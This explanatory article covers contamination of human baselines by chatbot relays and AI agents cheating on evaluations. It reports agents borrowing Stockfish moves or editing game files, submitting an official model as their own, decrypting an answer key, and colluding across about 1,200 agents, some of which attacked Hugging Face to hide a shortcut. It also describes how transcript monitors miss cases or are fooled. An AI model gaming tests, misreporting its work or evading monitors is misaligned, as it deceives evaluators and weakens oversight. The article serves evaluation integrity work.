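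In *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025), another laboratory reported obvious signs of a language model in up to 45% of submissions. One answer included the words "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

The 8% figure counts people who paste text from a chatbot. Estimates are much lower for AI agents that complete a whole survey without a person. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, reports that the company recruited 5,200 participants across ten platforms and detected agents in at most 1% of responses outside Mechanical Turk. The detected rate would also be low if Prolific's detector missed the best agents. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who has shown that agents can pass survey checks, objects in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) that Prolific has a financial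 stake in such results and hasn't let outsiders test the detector.

Xu and Malkin tried three commercial browser agents themselves in February 2026. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times. Anthropic's Claude completed 35 of its 90 attempts, and Perplexity's agent completed 28. The agents nearly always answered yes to the survey's question about whether AI had helped, so the question is a surprisingly good check. It may stop working, because a user could instruct an agent to lie.

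### What relayed answers do to a human baseline

Researchers often judge a model by comparing it with people. If some of those people relay the questions to the same model, the comparison is partly between the model and itself. Let *h* be the score of people working alone, *m* the model's score, and *f* the share of supposedly human answers that come from the model. The measured human baseline is then

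*b* = (1 − *f*) × *h* + *f* × *m*

and the measured gap between model and people shrinks from *m* − *h* to (1 − *f*) × (*m* − *h*). If people score 60%, the model scores 90% and 40% of the answers are relayed, the baseline rises to 72% and the gap falls from 30 points to 18.

Someone who knew *f* could correct the error, but the estimates of *f* are too rough. With a measured baseline of 72%, Veselovsky and colleagues' range of 33–46% would put the true human score between 57% and 63%.

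Relaying can also be selective. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67% of the suspected AI users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 91% of the other participants, although leading chatbots got it right. Perhaps the suspected users pasted the questions that needed written answers into a chatbot and clicked through the others without reading them. However, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, so the difference may have more to do with that platform's workers than with AI.

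The damage is worst when people are supposed to grade a model's output, because if a rater passes the job to a model, that model is grading another model's work or its own. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 58 had done so to evaluate models. Forty-four had noticed workers using language models, and six of those had kept the answers in their data without any special treatment.

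Unusually fast completion is a poor clue to AI use, though 28 of the 44 researchers mentioned it. The participants Xu and Malkin suspected were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes against six for everyone else. Odd questions worked better. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspects named a scientist, six of them Alan Turing, compared with one of the other 153 participants.

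Preventing the relay is harder than spotting it. When Xu and Malkin blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, their estimate of AI use fell to about 27%, but 29% of the participants gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. On Prolific, suspected cases fell from four in 50 to none with a polite request not to use AI, but the difference could be chance. For studies that depend on human answers, Xu and Malkin suggest screen recording or the locked-down browsers that some universities use for exams. A participant with a second device could still get round either one.

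## AI agents that hand in a stronger solver's work

An AI agent with a command line can start other programs, download files and call other models. This lets it hand in the work of a program or model that is better at the task than it is. Researchers have caught agents doing this in two tests, one of playing chess and one of training a language model.

### Borrowing moves from Stockfish

In early 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, had language models play chess against the engine Stockfish. Each agent played Black and entered its moves through a command line. Palisade told the agent to win against a powerful chess engine and suggested that it look around first, but didn't tell it how to choose its moves.

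None of these models had a realistic chance of winning by playing chess. *Game Arena* (2026), which tests models on chess in text form, rates OpenAI's o3 at 1009 and the newer GPT-5.2 at 933. Regan lists Stockfish 16 at 3544. Under the Elo formula, o3 would score about one point against it in every two million games. The two rating scales may not match, but even an error of several hundred points would leave o3 with almost no chance.

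Palisade counted hacking attempts in 36% (about 44) of its 123 runs of o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The 36% figure combines two kinds of behaviour.

In assisted play, the agent starts a second copy of Stockfish, gives it the current position and plays whatever move it recommends. This is a relay, with the second copy as the expert. Every move is legal and the game is real, but the opponent is effectively playing the second copy instead of the agent.

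In tampering, the agent changes the game itself. *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, Chess.com's report on the study, describes agents that rewrote the stored position to give themselves a winning one. Stockfish resigned once its evaluation showed it 500 centipawns behind, roughly the value of a rook. Other agents replaced the opposing engine. Tampering is not a relay, because nobody supplies good moves for the agent to pass on.

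A relay is a poor way to follow an instruction to win. If both copies of Stockfish are equally strong, the engine is playing itself and the most likely result is a draw. The agent can expect about half a point per game, which makes the Mislead gap *G* about 0.50. It could do better by giving its own copy more computing time. Tampering can produce a win within a few commands, so an agent that pursues only the win has more reason to tamper than to relay.

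Editing the game file and relaying an engine's moves also leave different evidence. Replaying the recorded moves exposes an altered position, because no legal move leads to it. A relayed game passes this check, although Regan's test would quickly show that a player rated about 1000 hadn't chosen those moves. The agent's command history exposes both methods, since it shows the agent editing the file or starting an engine.

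Fortune (2025) reports that o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 were quick to cheat, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only when prompted. According to *Sign Of Real Intelligence?*, the prompt described Stockfish as "exceptionally strong" and "immune to confusion". After receiving it, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from almost never cheating to cheating more than two-thirds of the time.

When Palisade repeated the experiment with o3, the model hacked in 88% of runs. In a separate replication, o3 hacked in 72% of runs under the original instructions and 12% when they also included "Please don't cheat". Because the hacking rate varies this much with the instructions, it shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

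### Later models and a hint for sale

Palisade tested models from 2024 and early 2025, which AI companies have since replaced several times. Gerson and Aditya adapted the experiment for o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which came out in late 2025. They hid the engine's code so that an agent couldn't learn from it that the opponent was Stockfish. They also added a simpler game, noughts and crosses on a six-by-six board where four in a row wins.

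The main addition was a legitimate way to get help. The agent could ask for a hint, which gave it the best move but deducted points, in effect a permitted relay with a penalty. In the simpler game, a win earned 10 points and a draw or loss deducted 1. If a hint deducts 7 points, an agent that wins with one hint finishes with 3. If it deducts 11, the agent finishes with −1, the same score as if it had lost without a hint.

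Gerson and Aditya ran each model 20 times at each price and measured

hint-hack ratio = hint runs / (hint runs + hack runs)

In both games, the ratio fell roughly linearly as the point penalty for taking a hint increased. All three models almost never took a hint when the penalty was 11 points. GPT-5 was the most likely to choose the hint over hacking, and Gemini 3 Pro the least. Smaller models, including o3-mini, often took the hint even when it was useless.

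So newer models still hacked, but less often when they could get help honestly on reasonable terms. The ratio combines all kinds of hacking, so it doesn't show how often models borrowed moves. A summary of o3's reasoning from one run that ended in a hack hints at borrowing. The model considered inspecting the opponent's code to "replicate its AI search method", which would have let it use the opponent's own skill against it.

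An examiner who wants to test only chess can withhold access to the command line. In *ChessArena* (2025), language models play one another, and each chooses its move from a description of the current position, with no way to start an engine. This setup can't show what a model would do if an engine were available.

### Handing in a finished model

In the second test, agents do post-training, a job that AI companies do themselves. A newly trained language model, called a base model, is good at continuing a text but poor at following instructions. Post-training is further training that turns it into a useful assistant, called an instruction-tuned model. Companies often publish both versions.

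*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents can do this work alone. An agent received a small base model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one H100, a powerful processor for AI. It had to improve the model's score on the benchmark and save its best version in a folder called "final_model". The 28 tasks paired each of four base models with each of seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, programming, function calling (writing correct commands for other software), creative writing and health advice.

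The companies' own instruction-tuned versions were a few minutes' download away, and much better than anything the agents usually produced:

| What the examiner scores | Average score |
|---|---|
| Base models, untrained | 7.5% |
| Base models, untrained, with a few worked examples in the prompt | 18.1% |
| Models trained by Kimi K2.5 | 10.3% |
| Models trained by the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2% |
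| Official instruction-tuned models | 51.1% |

The base models score low partly because they often give answers in the wrong format. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach around 30% fairly easily by teaching the models to follow instructions and format their answers, and they expect further gains to be harder.

Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, once made several failed attempts to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and then submitted the official instruction-tuned version, Qwen3-1.7B, instead. It wrote in a note in its code that its own attempts had produced garbage, so "we'll use the instruct model as our final submission".

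Here the agent submits the stronger model itself instead of relaying questions to it, so the examiner questions that model directly. The agent is like a student who sends a tutor to sit the exam. The answers do come from the submitted model, but the agent falsely implies that it trained the model.

Claude had done the same in an earlier version of the test with simpler instructions, downloading an instruction-tuned model instead of training the base one. In another early run, OpenAI's Codex agent altered the evaluation software to raise its score, which is tampering rather than relaying. Rank and colleagues responded by rewriting the instructions and adding a judge. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a later test that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, notes that several of PostTrainBench's rules look like patches added after early runs.

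Under the final rule, the agent may not fine-tune any model except the one provided or download an instruction-tuned version of it, and must submit a version that it trained itself. In one run, Claude noticed that the official Qwen model was good at function calling, reread the instructions and concluded that it had to use the base model. So a written rule can stop a substitution, though it didn't stop Kimi K2.5.

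When Rank and colleagues extended the test to more agents, they found only one substituted model among the added agents, compared with 23 cases of contamination, such as training on the benchmark's own questions.

Swapping in the official model would not always have raised an agent's score. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's official version scored 67%. The agent had trained the model for that one test, whereas Google had trained its version for general use.

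### What one substitution is worth

The benchmark's scoring formula makes it possible to work out how much a substitution would earn. Rank and colleagues weight each target benchmark by

*w* = 1 / (*S*_instruct − *S*_base)

and then scale the weights so that they add up to 1. A benchmark on which official post-training makes little difference therefore counts for more. On a hard mathematics competition the official models beat the base models by 27.5 points, and on function calling by 83.5. After scaling, the weights are 0.2265 and 0.0746. Multiplying each gap by its weight gives about 6.2 points in both cases.

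The product is the same for all seven benchmarks because the weight cancels the gap. An agent whose own training achieved nothing would gain about 6.2 points overall by substituting the official models for its own on any one benchmark. This takes four substitutions, one for each base model, so each undetected substitution is worth about 1.6 points on average. Kimi K2.5, which did each task once, scored 10.3 in total, so an extra 1.6 points would have raised its score by about 15%.

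### A judge that reads the code

The judge in PostTrainBench is another AI agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex. After each run, it reads the code left by the agent being tested, which its instructions call a "student". It then writes a one-line verdict on whether the student trained on the benchmark's data and another on whether the student used a forbidden model.

The rules for the judge allow the student to download another model to look at it or run it for comparison, and to continue training a model that it had already trained from the permitted base. The student may not fine-tune someone else's finished model, study that model's internals or put it in the submission folder.

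If the judge finds a violation, the run gets the base model's score. This is a sensible correction for measurement, since an agent that submits somebody else's model has shown no improvement of its own. It is a weak deterrent, however. Let *b* be the base model's score, *i* the official model's score, *h* the score the agent could get honestly, and *q* the chance that the judge catches a substitution. An agent that substitutes can expect

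*q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *i*

Honest work gives a higher expected score only if

*q* > (*i* − *h*) / (*i* − *b*)

With the average scores, *b* is 7.5 and *i* is 51.1. To remove the incentive to substitute, the judge would have to catch at least 64% of substitutions for Claude Opus 4.6, whose honest score is 23.2, and about 94% for an agent at Kimi K2.5's level. If an agent's training has failed completely, its honest score is *b*, the same score it would get if caught, so only a perfect judge would remove the incentive. Kimi K2.5 was in roughly that position when it gave up on training.

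The calculation assumes that an agent knows the penalty and cares only about the score. The printed instructions give the rules but mention neither the judge nor the penalty, so the penalty probably had little influence on what the agents did.

*To Train or To Game*, a commentary on the benchmark, criticises this reliance on correcting scores afterwards. It argues that the easiest way to improve the score is often illegitimate, and that an agent has no meaningful reason to distinguish training a model from gaming the evaluation. The table shows that the first point is right. The second goes too far, because the instructions draw that distinction and Claude acted on it in at least one run. But the commentary is right that the benchmark ends up measuring both how well agents train models and how they behave when the checks are imperfect.

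Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may produce both false positives and false negatives. Kimi K2.5's substitution was easy to detect because the agent explained it in the code. An agent that downloaded the model with a typed command and saved no script would leave the judge less to read. The examiner could address this by also comparing the submitted file with the published official model. An exact copy would match perfectly, and the weights of a copy with a little extra training would probably still be much closer to the official model's than to the base model's.

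The benchmark's makers plan to keep updating it with newer base models and harder targets. The 23.2% result is from March 2026 and is already old by the field's standards. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about six months earlier, scored 9.9%. As agents get better at training, *h* rises and they gain less from substitution, unless the official models improve just as quickly.

### When a tool is a relay

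Using a tool is often part of the skill that a test measures. A calculator does all the work in an arithmetic test but only a small part of it in a physics exam. Whether an agent's use of a stronger system counts as a relay likewise depends on what the examiner says the score measures.

If a very simple script with access to the same tool would score as well as the agent, the score reflects the tool. A few lines of code can pass each chess position to Stockfish and play its reply, so an agent that does the same has shown no chess skill. A similarly short script could download the official models in PostTrainBench and score 51.1%, more than double the best agent's score. But no short script can train a base model to score 89% on function calling, even with full internet access.

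ProgramBench, which Meta released in May 2026, deliberately gives the agent access to the expert, a working program that the agent can run but not read. The agent has to write new code that behaves the same way. Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a revised set of 50 such tasks, reports that four leading agents spent 23% to 34% of their actions running the original program to see what it did. This isn't a relay, because the agent must still use what it observes to write its own program. Submitting a few lines that called the original would be a relay, and would pass every test if the original were still on the machine during marking, so the examiner has to remove it first.

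An agent can also use a stronger model as a teacher. Rank and colleagues think that agents will probably need distillation or other advanced methods to match the official models. A distilled model answers without its teacher, so a good result is evidence that the agent can train models, not just download a stronger one and submit it.

A test's rules may also forbid training a model on another model's output. Some PostTrainBench tasks gave agents a key to OpenAI's API for marking answers and warned them not to use it for anything else. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted that it wasn't allowed to use the API to write training examples. Around the seventh hour, after hours of failed training, it used the API to write them. Rank and colleagues suspect that the warning had dropped out of the text the model could still see. The agent broke a rule, but this was not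 a relay, because the model it trained would have had to answer the test questions itself.

The examiner's instructions matter more for blame than for the score. Kimi K2.5 had a written rule against submitting another model. The early Claude run had simpler instructions, so it is harder to say what that agent should have known. Palisade's agents had a command line, were told to win, and had no rule against using chess engines. A programmer with the same instructions might well have started a second engine and thought it a clever solution. But ordinary chess forbids outside help, the models had certainly read about that rule, and several of them played on without help. I think the instructions were too ambiguous for the results to show much about dishonesty.

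They are still good evidence that a win in that setup can't measure chess skill. Starting an engine and feeding it the right positions takes some skill with computers, and an examiner measuring resourcefulness could fairly give credit for it. The same run could then pass a test of resourcefulness and fail a test of chess skill.

An examiner who wants to allow help and still measure the agent's own contribution can deduct points for help, as Gerson and Aditya did with their hints. If a hint carries a 7-point deduction, a win that needed it scores 3 instead of 10. But this works only if the agent can't get the same help elsewhere without losing points, and an agent with a command line may find another engine on the machine or download one.

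## Answers found or shared during a test

An agent that can find a written answer doesn't need a chess engine or a stronger model. The answer may be on a website, in files that the agent's developer supplied, or in a message from another agent taking the same test.

### Answer keys on the web

Many benchmarks are public so that different laboratories can run the same test. People copy the questions to data-hosting sites, forums and exam-preparation pages, so an agent that searches the web may find the question and its answer. Researchers call this search-time contamination. It can happen even if the model was never trained on the benchmark.

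Ziwen Han and colleagues at Scale AI reported in 2025 that search agents had retrieved labelled benchmark data for about 3% of questions. When the researchers blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, accuracy on those questions fell by about 15%. A 15% drop on 3% of the questions changes the overall score by less than half a percentage point. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also gives the 15% figure in *Background*, its introduction to cheating on evaluations.

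Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, argue that matching web addresses, as Scale AI did, is too crude. It misses forums and question banks, and it counts pages that don't contain the answer. They separate three kinds of leak and detect each differently:

- **Benchmark metadata:** the search results include sites that host benchmarks or exam questions. A program looks for known patterns in the addresses.
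- **Question context:** the agent opens a page containing the question's wording or source passage, but no answer. A program measures the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question.
- **Explicit answer:** the page contains both question and answer. A language model reads the page and decides.

On one set of medical questions, the language model found 83% of the explicit leaks that people had identified and raised no false alarms. On another, 95% of its detections were correct.

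Wang and colleagues mainly tested Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks. On MedMCQA, the most exposed benchmark, the agent found explicit answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. In the turn after it opened a page with an explicit answer, its rate of correct answers rose from 19% to 79%. The researchers counted any turn without an answer as wrong, which somewhat exaggerates the increase.

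The paper claims that contamination can inflate scores by up to 4% on a subset of Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark. That matches the difference between the agent's 24.8% on all 149 questions and its 20.8% on those where no suspicious address turned up. But the agent found explicit answers to only three of the 149 questions, which could add at most two points. The rest of the difference may be because some questions were easier. On MedMCQA, by contrast, the agent did better on the questions that had no suspicious search results.

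Finding an answer also raises a score less if the agent could have answered correctly without it. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, a set based on the US medical licensing exam, yet it scored 97% with web search off and 99% with it on.

Limiting an agent to respectable sources doesn't always prevent leaks. Valyu, a research agent that seems to draw on curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, had no leaks on the same 100 questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

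### The BrowseComp case

BrowseComp tests whether an agent can find obscure information on the web. The OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* describes how Anthropic's model recognised that it was taking a test, identified the benchmark and decrypted the answers.

Encrypting a benchmark's answers keeps them out of ordinary search results, so an agent is unlikely to find them by accident. Encryption protects less well against an agent that goes looking for them, because anyone who runs a public benchmark must be able to decrypt the answers to mark the test.

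Getting the key took real skill, but BrowseComp is supposed to measure finding the information each question asks for.

### Answers supplied by the scaffold

Sometimes the developer supplies the answers. On 30 March 2026, a scaffold called ForgeCode topped the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks, with a pass rate of 81.8%. In *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, Stein, Brown and colleagues examined 364 ForgeCode transcripts using Meerkat, their AI auditing tool, which groups similar transcripts before searching them for evidence.

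They found that the scaffold had been giving the model notes in a file called AGENTS.md. On two tasks, the notes clearly contained the exact answers. One note recorded that an earlier run had failed because it gave the wrong name, and included the right one. The model copied that name into its answer, then checked it against the same note.

To estimate an honest score, Stein and colleagues replaced the result of every run that referred to the file with that of the next-best entry using the same model. ForgeCode's pass rate fell to 71.7%, which would have put it 14th. The drop equals about nine of the benchmark's 89 tasks, although the clear evidence concerns only two. The corrected figure is a reasonable estimate of what the model could do without the notes, but it doesn't show that all nine tasks involved cheating.

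Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity Update* says that ForgeCode's agent had in several cases downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the file. The organisers changed those results to zero. They removed another entry, OB-1, from the leaderboard after finding encrypted solutions stored inside its program. A third entry, Pilot, had uploaded the folder of tests for each task. Its developer called this an accident, and the organisers removed the entry but invited a new submission.

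The organisers now require a transcript of every successful run, and an AI judge reads them all. If an agent exploits a loophole, such as finding the solution online, that run scores zero. If the developer supplied task-specific help or altered the benchmark, the organisers remove the whole entry. Developers can challenge the decisions, and the organisers promised to publish the judge so that developers could check their entries before submitting them.

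A transcript may not reveal answers stored inside the agent's own program. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), another benchmark, describes an auditor that also reads the code, looking for lists that match questions to answers, including answers hidden in comments or encoded text. Encrypted answers like OB-1's would be harder to recognise, though an auditor could still flag the unreadable data.

Terminal-Bench also had faults that made scores too low. Version 2.1, released in May 2026, fixed 28 of the 89 tasks (Terminal-Bench, 2026). Buchanan, Linderman and Re found in *Benchmarks as Software* that the repairs raised scores by up to 12 points but barely changed the ranking of 19 agents.

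### Exposure and confirmed leaks

In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) distinguished between whether an agent could have found an answer and whether it did. They audited nine set-ups from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers coding, web browsing, science and customer service. For each set-up they considered whether the answers were available for training, whether the agent could look them up during the test, and whether the test software itself gave them away.

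A route counted as closed only if complete evidence showed that it was. None of the 27 routes met that standard, partly because records were missing. Actual leaks were confirmed in only four set-ups, all through the test software.

Records showed 29 visits to copies of a benchmark called GAIA, but Yang and colleagues left the verdict as unknown because the visits came from a different scaffold than the one under audit.

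They also tried 40 web searches for 20 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. Seven searches led directly to the correct fix and another 23 led to part of it. An agent with web access could have run the same searches, but the experiment doesn't show that any agent did.

It is harder to prove that a model memorised answers in training, because there is no lookup to record. Yang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 descriptions of bugs and allowed it three guesses at which files the programmers had changed to fix each one. It succeeded on 71% of bugs from the benchmark and 61% of similar bugs from the same projects. With 100 pairs of bugs, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −3 to +23 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The comparison bugs were also public, and the model might have memorised some of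 them.

Another audit looked for weaknesses in the marking. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that an agent built to exploit the test software scored about 100% on six of eight benchmarks without solving a single task. The agent tampered with the tests rather than borrowing answers, but its results show that a perfect score is not always evidence of skill.

### Agents that shared a solution

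In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a difficult cybersecurity benchmark. To prove that it has succeeded, an agent submits a secret string called a flag. The agents were supposed to work separately, but METR (2026), an evaluation group that investigated with the nonprofit Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 of them had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating* reports that one agent worked out within hours how to produce a valid flag for any task, and the whole group could then use the method. The published version of ExploitGym also checks whether an agent used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's internal version checked only the flag, so it could not distinguish a solved task from a borrowed method.

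The agents didn't know this, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face for days, trying to learn how the nonexistent check worked so that they could hide their shortcut. The attack didn't improve their scores.

Sharing can greatly inflate a score credited to one agent. Suppose 100 agents try the same task, and each has a 2% chance of solving it alone. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

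If the first agent to succeed tells the rest the answer, each agent has about an 87% chance of handing in a correct answer. The Mislead gap *G* is then 0.85. The group can solve such tasks 87% of the time, but a customer who buys one agent will get one that solves them 2% of the time.

Sharing also makes the result look more certain than it is. A hundred separate successes would be strong evidence that an agent can do the task, but if one agent succeeds and 99 copy its answer, the examiner has evidence of only one success. An examiner who wants the score of a single agent has to rerun the test with the agents isolated from each other, or use only work done before the first message.

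Credit was especially hard to divide in OpenAI's case because the agents had organised themselves. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes a hierarchy in which one agent assigned jobs to others. A final answer could therefore depend on many agents' work, and the submitting agent's transcript would show only part of it.

### How CAISI reviews transcripts

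An agent's transcript can run to dozens of pages, and an evaluation may produce thousands of them. CAISI therefore uses language models to search for cheating and people to check what they find. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes the process:

1. Evaluators write a list of the kinds of cheating they expect on a benchmark, with examples of what to flag and what to leave alone. A general category covers anything unexpected.
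2. Software combines the list with the transcript, including the instructions, the agent's messages, its tool calls and the results. It adds the agent's original score and information about the intended solution.
3. Three language models review this material separately. For each suspected case, a reviewer gives a category, a confidence from 1 to 10, a reason and the numbers of the relevant messages. It can also flag that the cheating led directly to a successful answer.
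4. The software averages the reviewers' scores. CAISI's published charts count cases with an average confidence of at least 5, so scores of 8, 6 and 2 would qualify, but 8, 4 and 2 would not.
5. People read the cited messages. They confirmed every case of successful cheating that CAISI reported.

The first versions of the tool were designed to flag too much. For example, evaluators might ask the reviewers to flag every internet search, then remove the innocent cases by hand and tighten the rules. Disagreements between reviewers helped expose unclear rules. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, evaluators should also save their own verdicts so they can test later versions of the tool against them.

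CAISI applied the tool to old transcripts and confirmed these cases:

| Benchmark | How the agent passed | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench, 40 hacking challenges | Found the flag or a walkthrough online | GPT-5: 3; o3: 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 bugs | Read a later version of the software in which someone had fixed the bug | o3: 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified, 498 bugs | Wrote code that passed the tests but didn't properly fix the bug | o4-mini: 5 |
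| CVE-Bench, 15 tasks | Caused the required effect without using the intended vulnerability | Several models |

Only the first two rows involve someone else's answer. In the others, the agents fooled the marking software with work of their own.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones. Every model CAISI examined on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and none of the guesses worked. Counting attempts will therefore show far more cheating than counting only successes.

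### Where transcript review goes wrong

Reviewers can mistake legitimate work for cheating. In hacking challenges, people hide flags in many odd places, and CAISI's reviewers raised false alarms until they received the official solutions. They also had trouble telling from a transcript whether the agent had succeeded, so CAISI gave them the score too.

Missed cases are harder to find than false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 runs involve cheating, and the reviewers catch 80 of them but also flag 2% of the honest runs. People then have 278 transcripts to read, of which 198 are from honest runs. They can clear those 198, but nobody will look at the 20 cheating runs that the reviewers missed.

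CAISI acknowledges that its tool may have missed cases. Stein and colleagues later found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%), which they say is about four times the earlier estimates. Their tool is also fairly easy to fool. When it was tested on a different task, finding traces of a hidden misuse campaign, specially chosen text made its already poor results about ten times worse.

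The reviewer may itself be untrustworthy. METR and Redwood Research relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the ExploitGym transcripts, because there were too many for people to read in the six days available. iTnews quotes them as saying they "cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol lied". They saw no specific cases of lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed.

CAISI also changed the tests. It now runs coding evaluations entirely offline, while cybersecurity agents can install software and visit approved sites. It made its instructions more precise. On CVE-Bench, it had banned looking up any extra information about a vulnerability, even though it considered downloading the target's source code reasonable. The new rule allows downloading the source code but bans looking up detailed analyses and ready-made attacks. Clearer instructions also reduced the reviewers' false alarms.

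CAISI has since contributed to a joint paper on transcript review with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and other evaluators. According to CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, the paper includes case studies using Inspect Scout, a free tool for building such reviews.

### How often agents try to cheat

In July 2026 AISI published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an analysis of five models on AISI's own cybersecurity tests. It defines cheating as using a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Common methods included searching for solutions online, attacking systems that weren't the target, and probing the test software for the answer. An AI monitor read each run, and AISI checked the monitor against cases that people had identified.

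The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the share of runs in which each model made an attempt:

| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

The GPT-5.4 figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a margin of error of about three points. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the differences among the three OpenAI models could be due to chance, but the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. AISI calls the figures lower bounds because the monitor may have missed cases. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results and says that, as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated those results.

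When asked, the models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they said it was wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was little better as evidence. Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and in 40% of GPT-5.6 Sol's cases the reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action. A record of what an agent did is therefore better evidence than its own explanation.

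### Correcting the score

Once an examiner has found a leak, there are several ways to correct the score. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, but looked up the answers to ten of them:

- Counting the ten as failures gives 50%. This is too harsh if the agent could have solved some of them honestly.
- Leaving them out gives 50 out of 90, or about 56%. This assumes that the ten tasks were about as hard as the rest.
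- Removing the leak and running the ten again measures what the agent can do without it. If it now solves seven, its score is 57%.

Terminal-Bench uses the first method, and PostTrainBench's judge similarly gives a disqualified run the base model's score. Both approaches are quick and may deter cheating, but a rerun measures skill better.

Anthropic used two of these methods after an improved detector found more unintended solutions in its BrowseComp results. Its system cards, the technical reports published with its models, give the figures for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

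| Model and set-up | Original score | Corrected score | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, one agent | 83.97% | 83.73% | Marked 3 more answers wrong |
| Opus 4.6, several agents | 86.81% | 86.57% | Reran 11 problems; 8 still correct |
| Sonnet 4.6, one agent | 74.72% | 74.01% | Marked 9 more answers wrong |
| Sonnet 4.6, several agents | 82.62% | 82.07% | Reran 11 problems; 5 still correct |

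The overall scores hardly changed, but the leaks had a considerable effect on the affected problems. On the 11 problems that Anthropic reran for Opus 4.6, *G* is 3/11 (about 0.27). For Sonnet 4.6, it is 6/11 (about 0.55). Marking all 11 of Opus 4.6's answers wrong would have lowered its score by almost 0.9 points instead of 0.24.

Reruns introduce their own bias because agents don't give the same answer every time, and some honest successes would fail on a second attempt. If an examiner reruns only suspicious successes, part of the drop in successes will be due to chance. Rerunning a similar number of unsuspicious successes would show how large that part is.

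The examiner also has to review the new transcripts, since an agent blocked from one copy of the answers may turn to another. Publishing the original score, the corrected score and the number of affected tasks lets readers see how much the leak contributed. It also lets them apply a stricter or more lenient correction if they disagree with the examiner's.

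## Declared routing and whose score it is

Some AI systems openly pass questions to stronger models. A router picks one of several models to answer each request. An orchestrator also splits the work among them and combines the results. The makers of these systems usually name the models and publish a score for the whole system, so they deceive nobody. But the score alone doesn't show how much the router or orchestrator contributed.

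### How the Conductor learns to delegate

The Conductor, an orchestrator from the Japanese company Sakana AI, is a small language model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). In *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*, Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) trained it to write instructions for a pool of larger models, called "workers", including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

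For each question, the Conductor writes a plan of up to five steps. For each step, it names a worker, gives instructions and lists the earlier answers the worker may see. In one example, a user wants a program that counts certain stretches of a list. The Conductor assigns one worker to devise an efficient method, then another, who can see the first worker's answer, to write the program. The last worker's answer becomes the Conductor's answer.

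The Conductor learns by trial and error. In training, each plan earns a reward:

- 0 if the software can't read the plan
- 0.5 if the plan is readable but leads to a wrong answer
- 1 if it leads to a correct answer

The Conductor writes 64 plans for the same question, and the training method compares each plan's reward *r* with the others:

*A* = (*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

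Suppose 16 plans lead to the correct answer and 48 are readable but fail. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation about 0.217, so *A* is about +1.73 for a successful plan and −0.58 for a failed one. Training then makes plans like the successful ones more likely. The Conductor is given no information about which worker is good at what, so it has to learn this from the results. The whole training run used 960 problems and two H100 processors.

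The trained Conductor beat its best worker on all seven benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Conductor | Best worker | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
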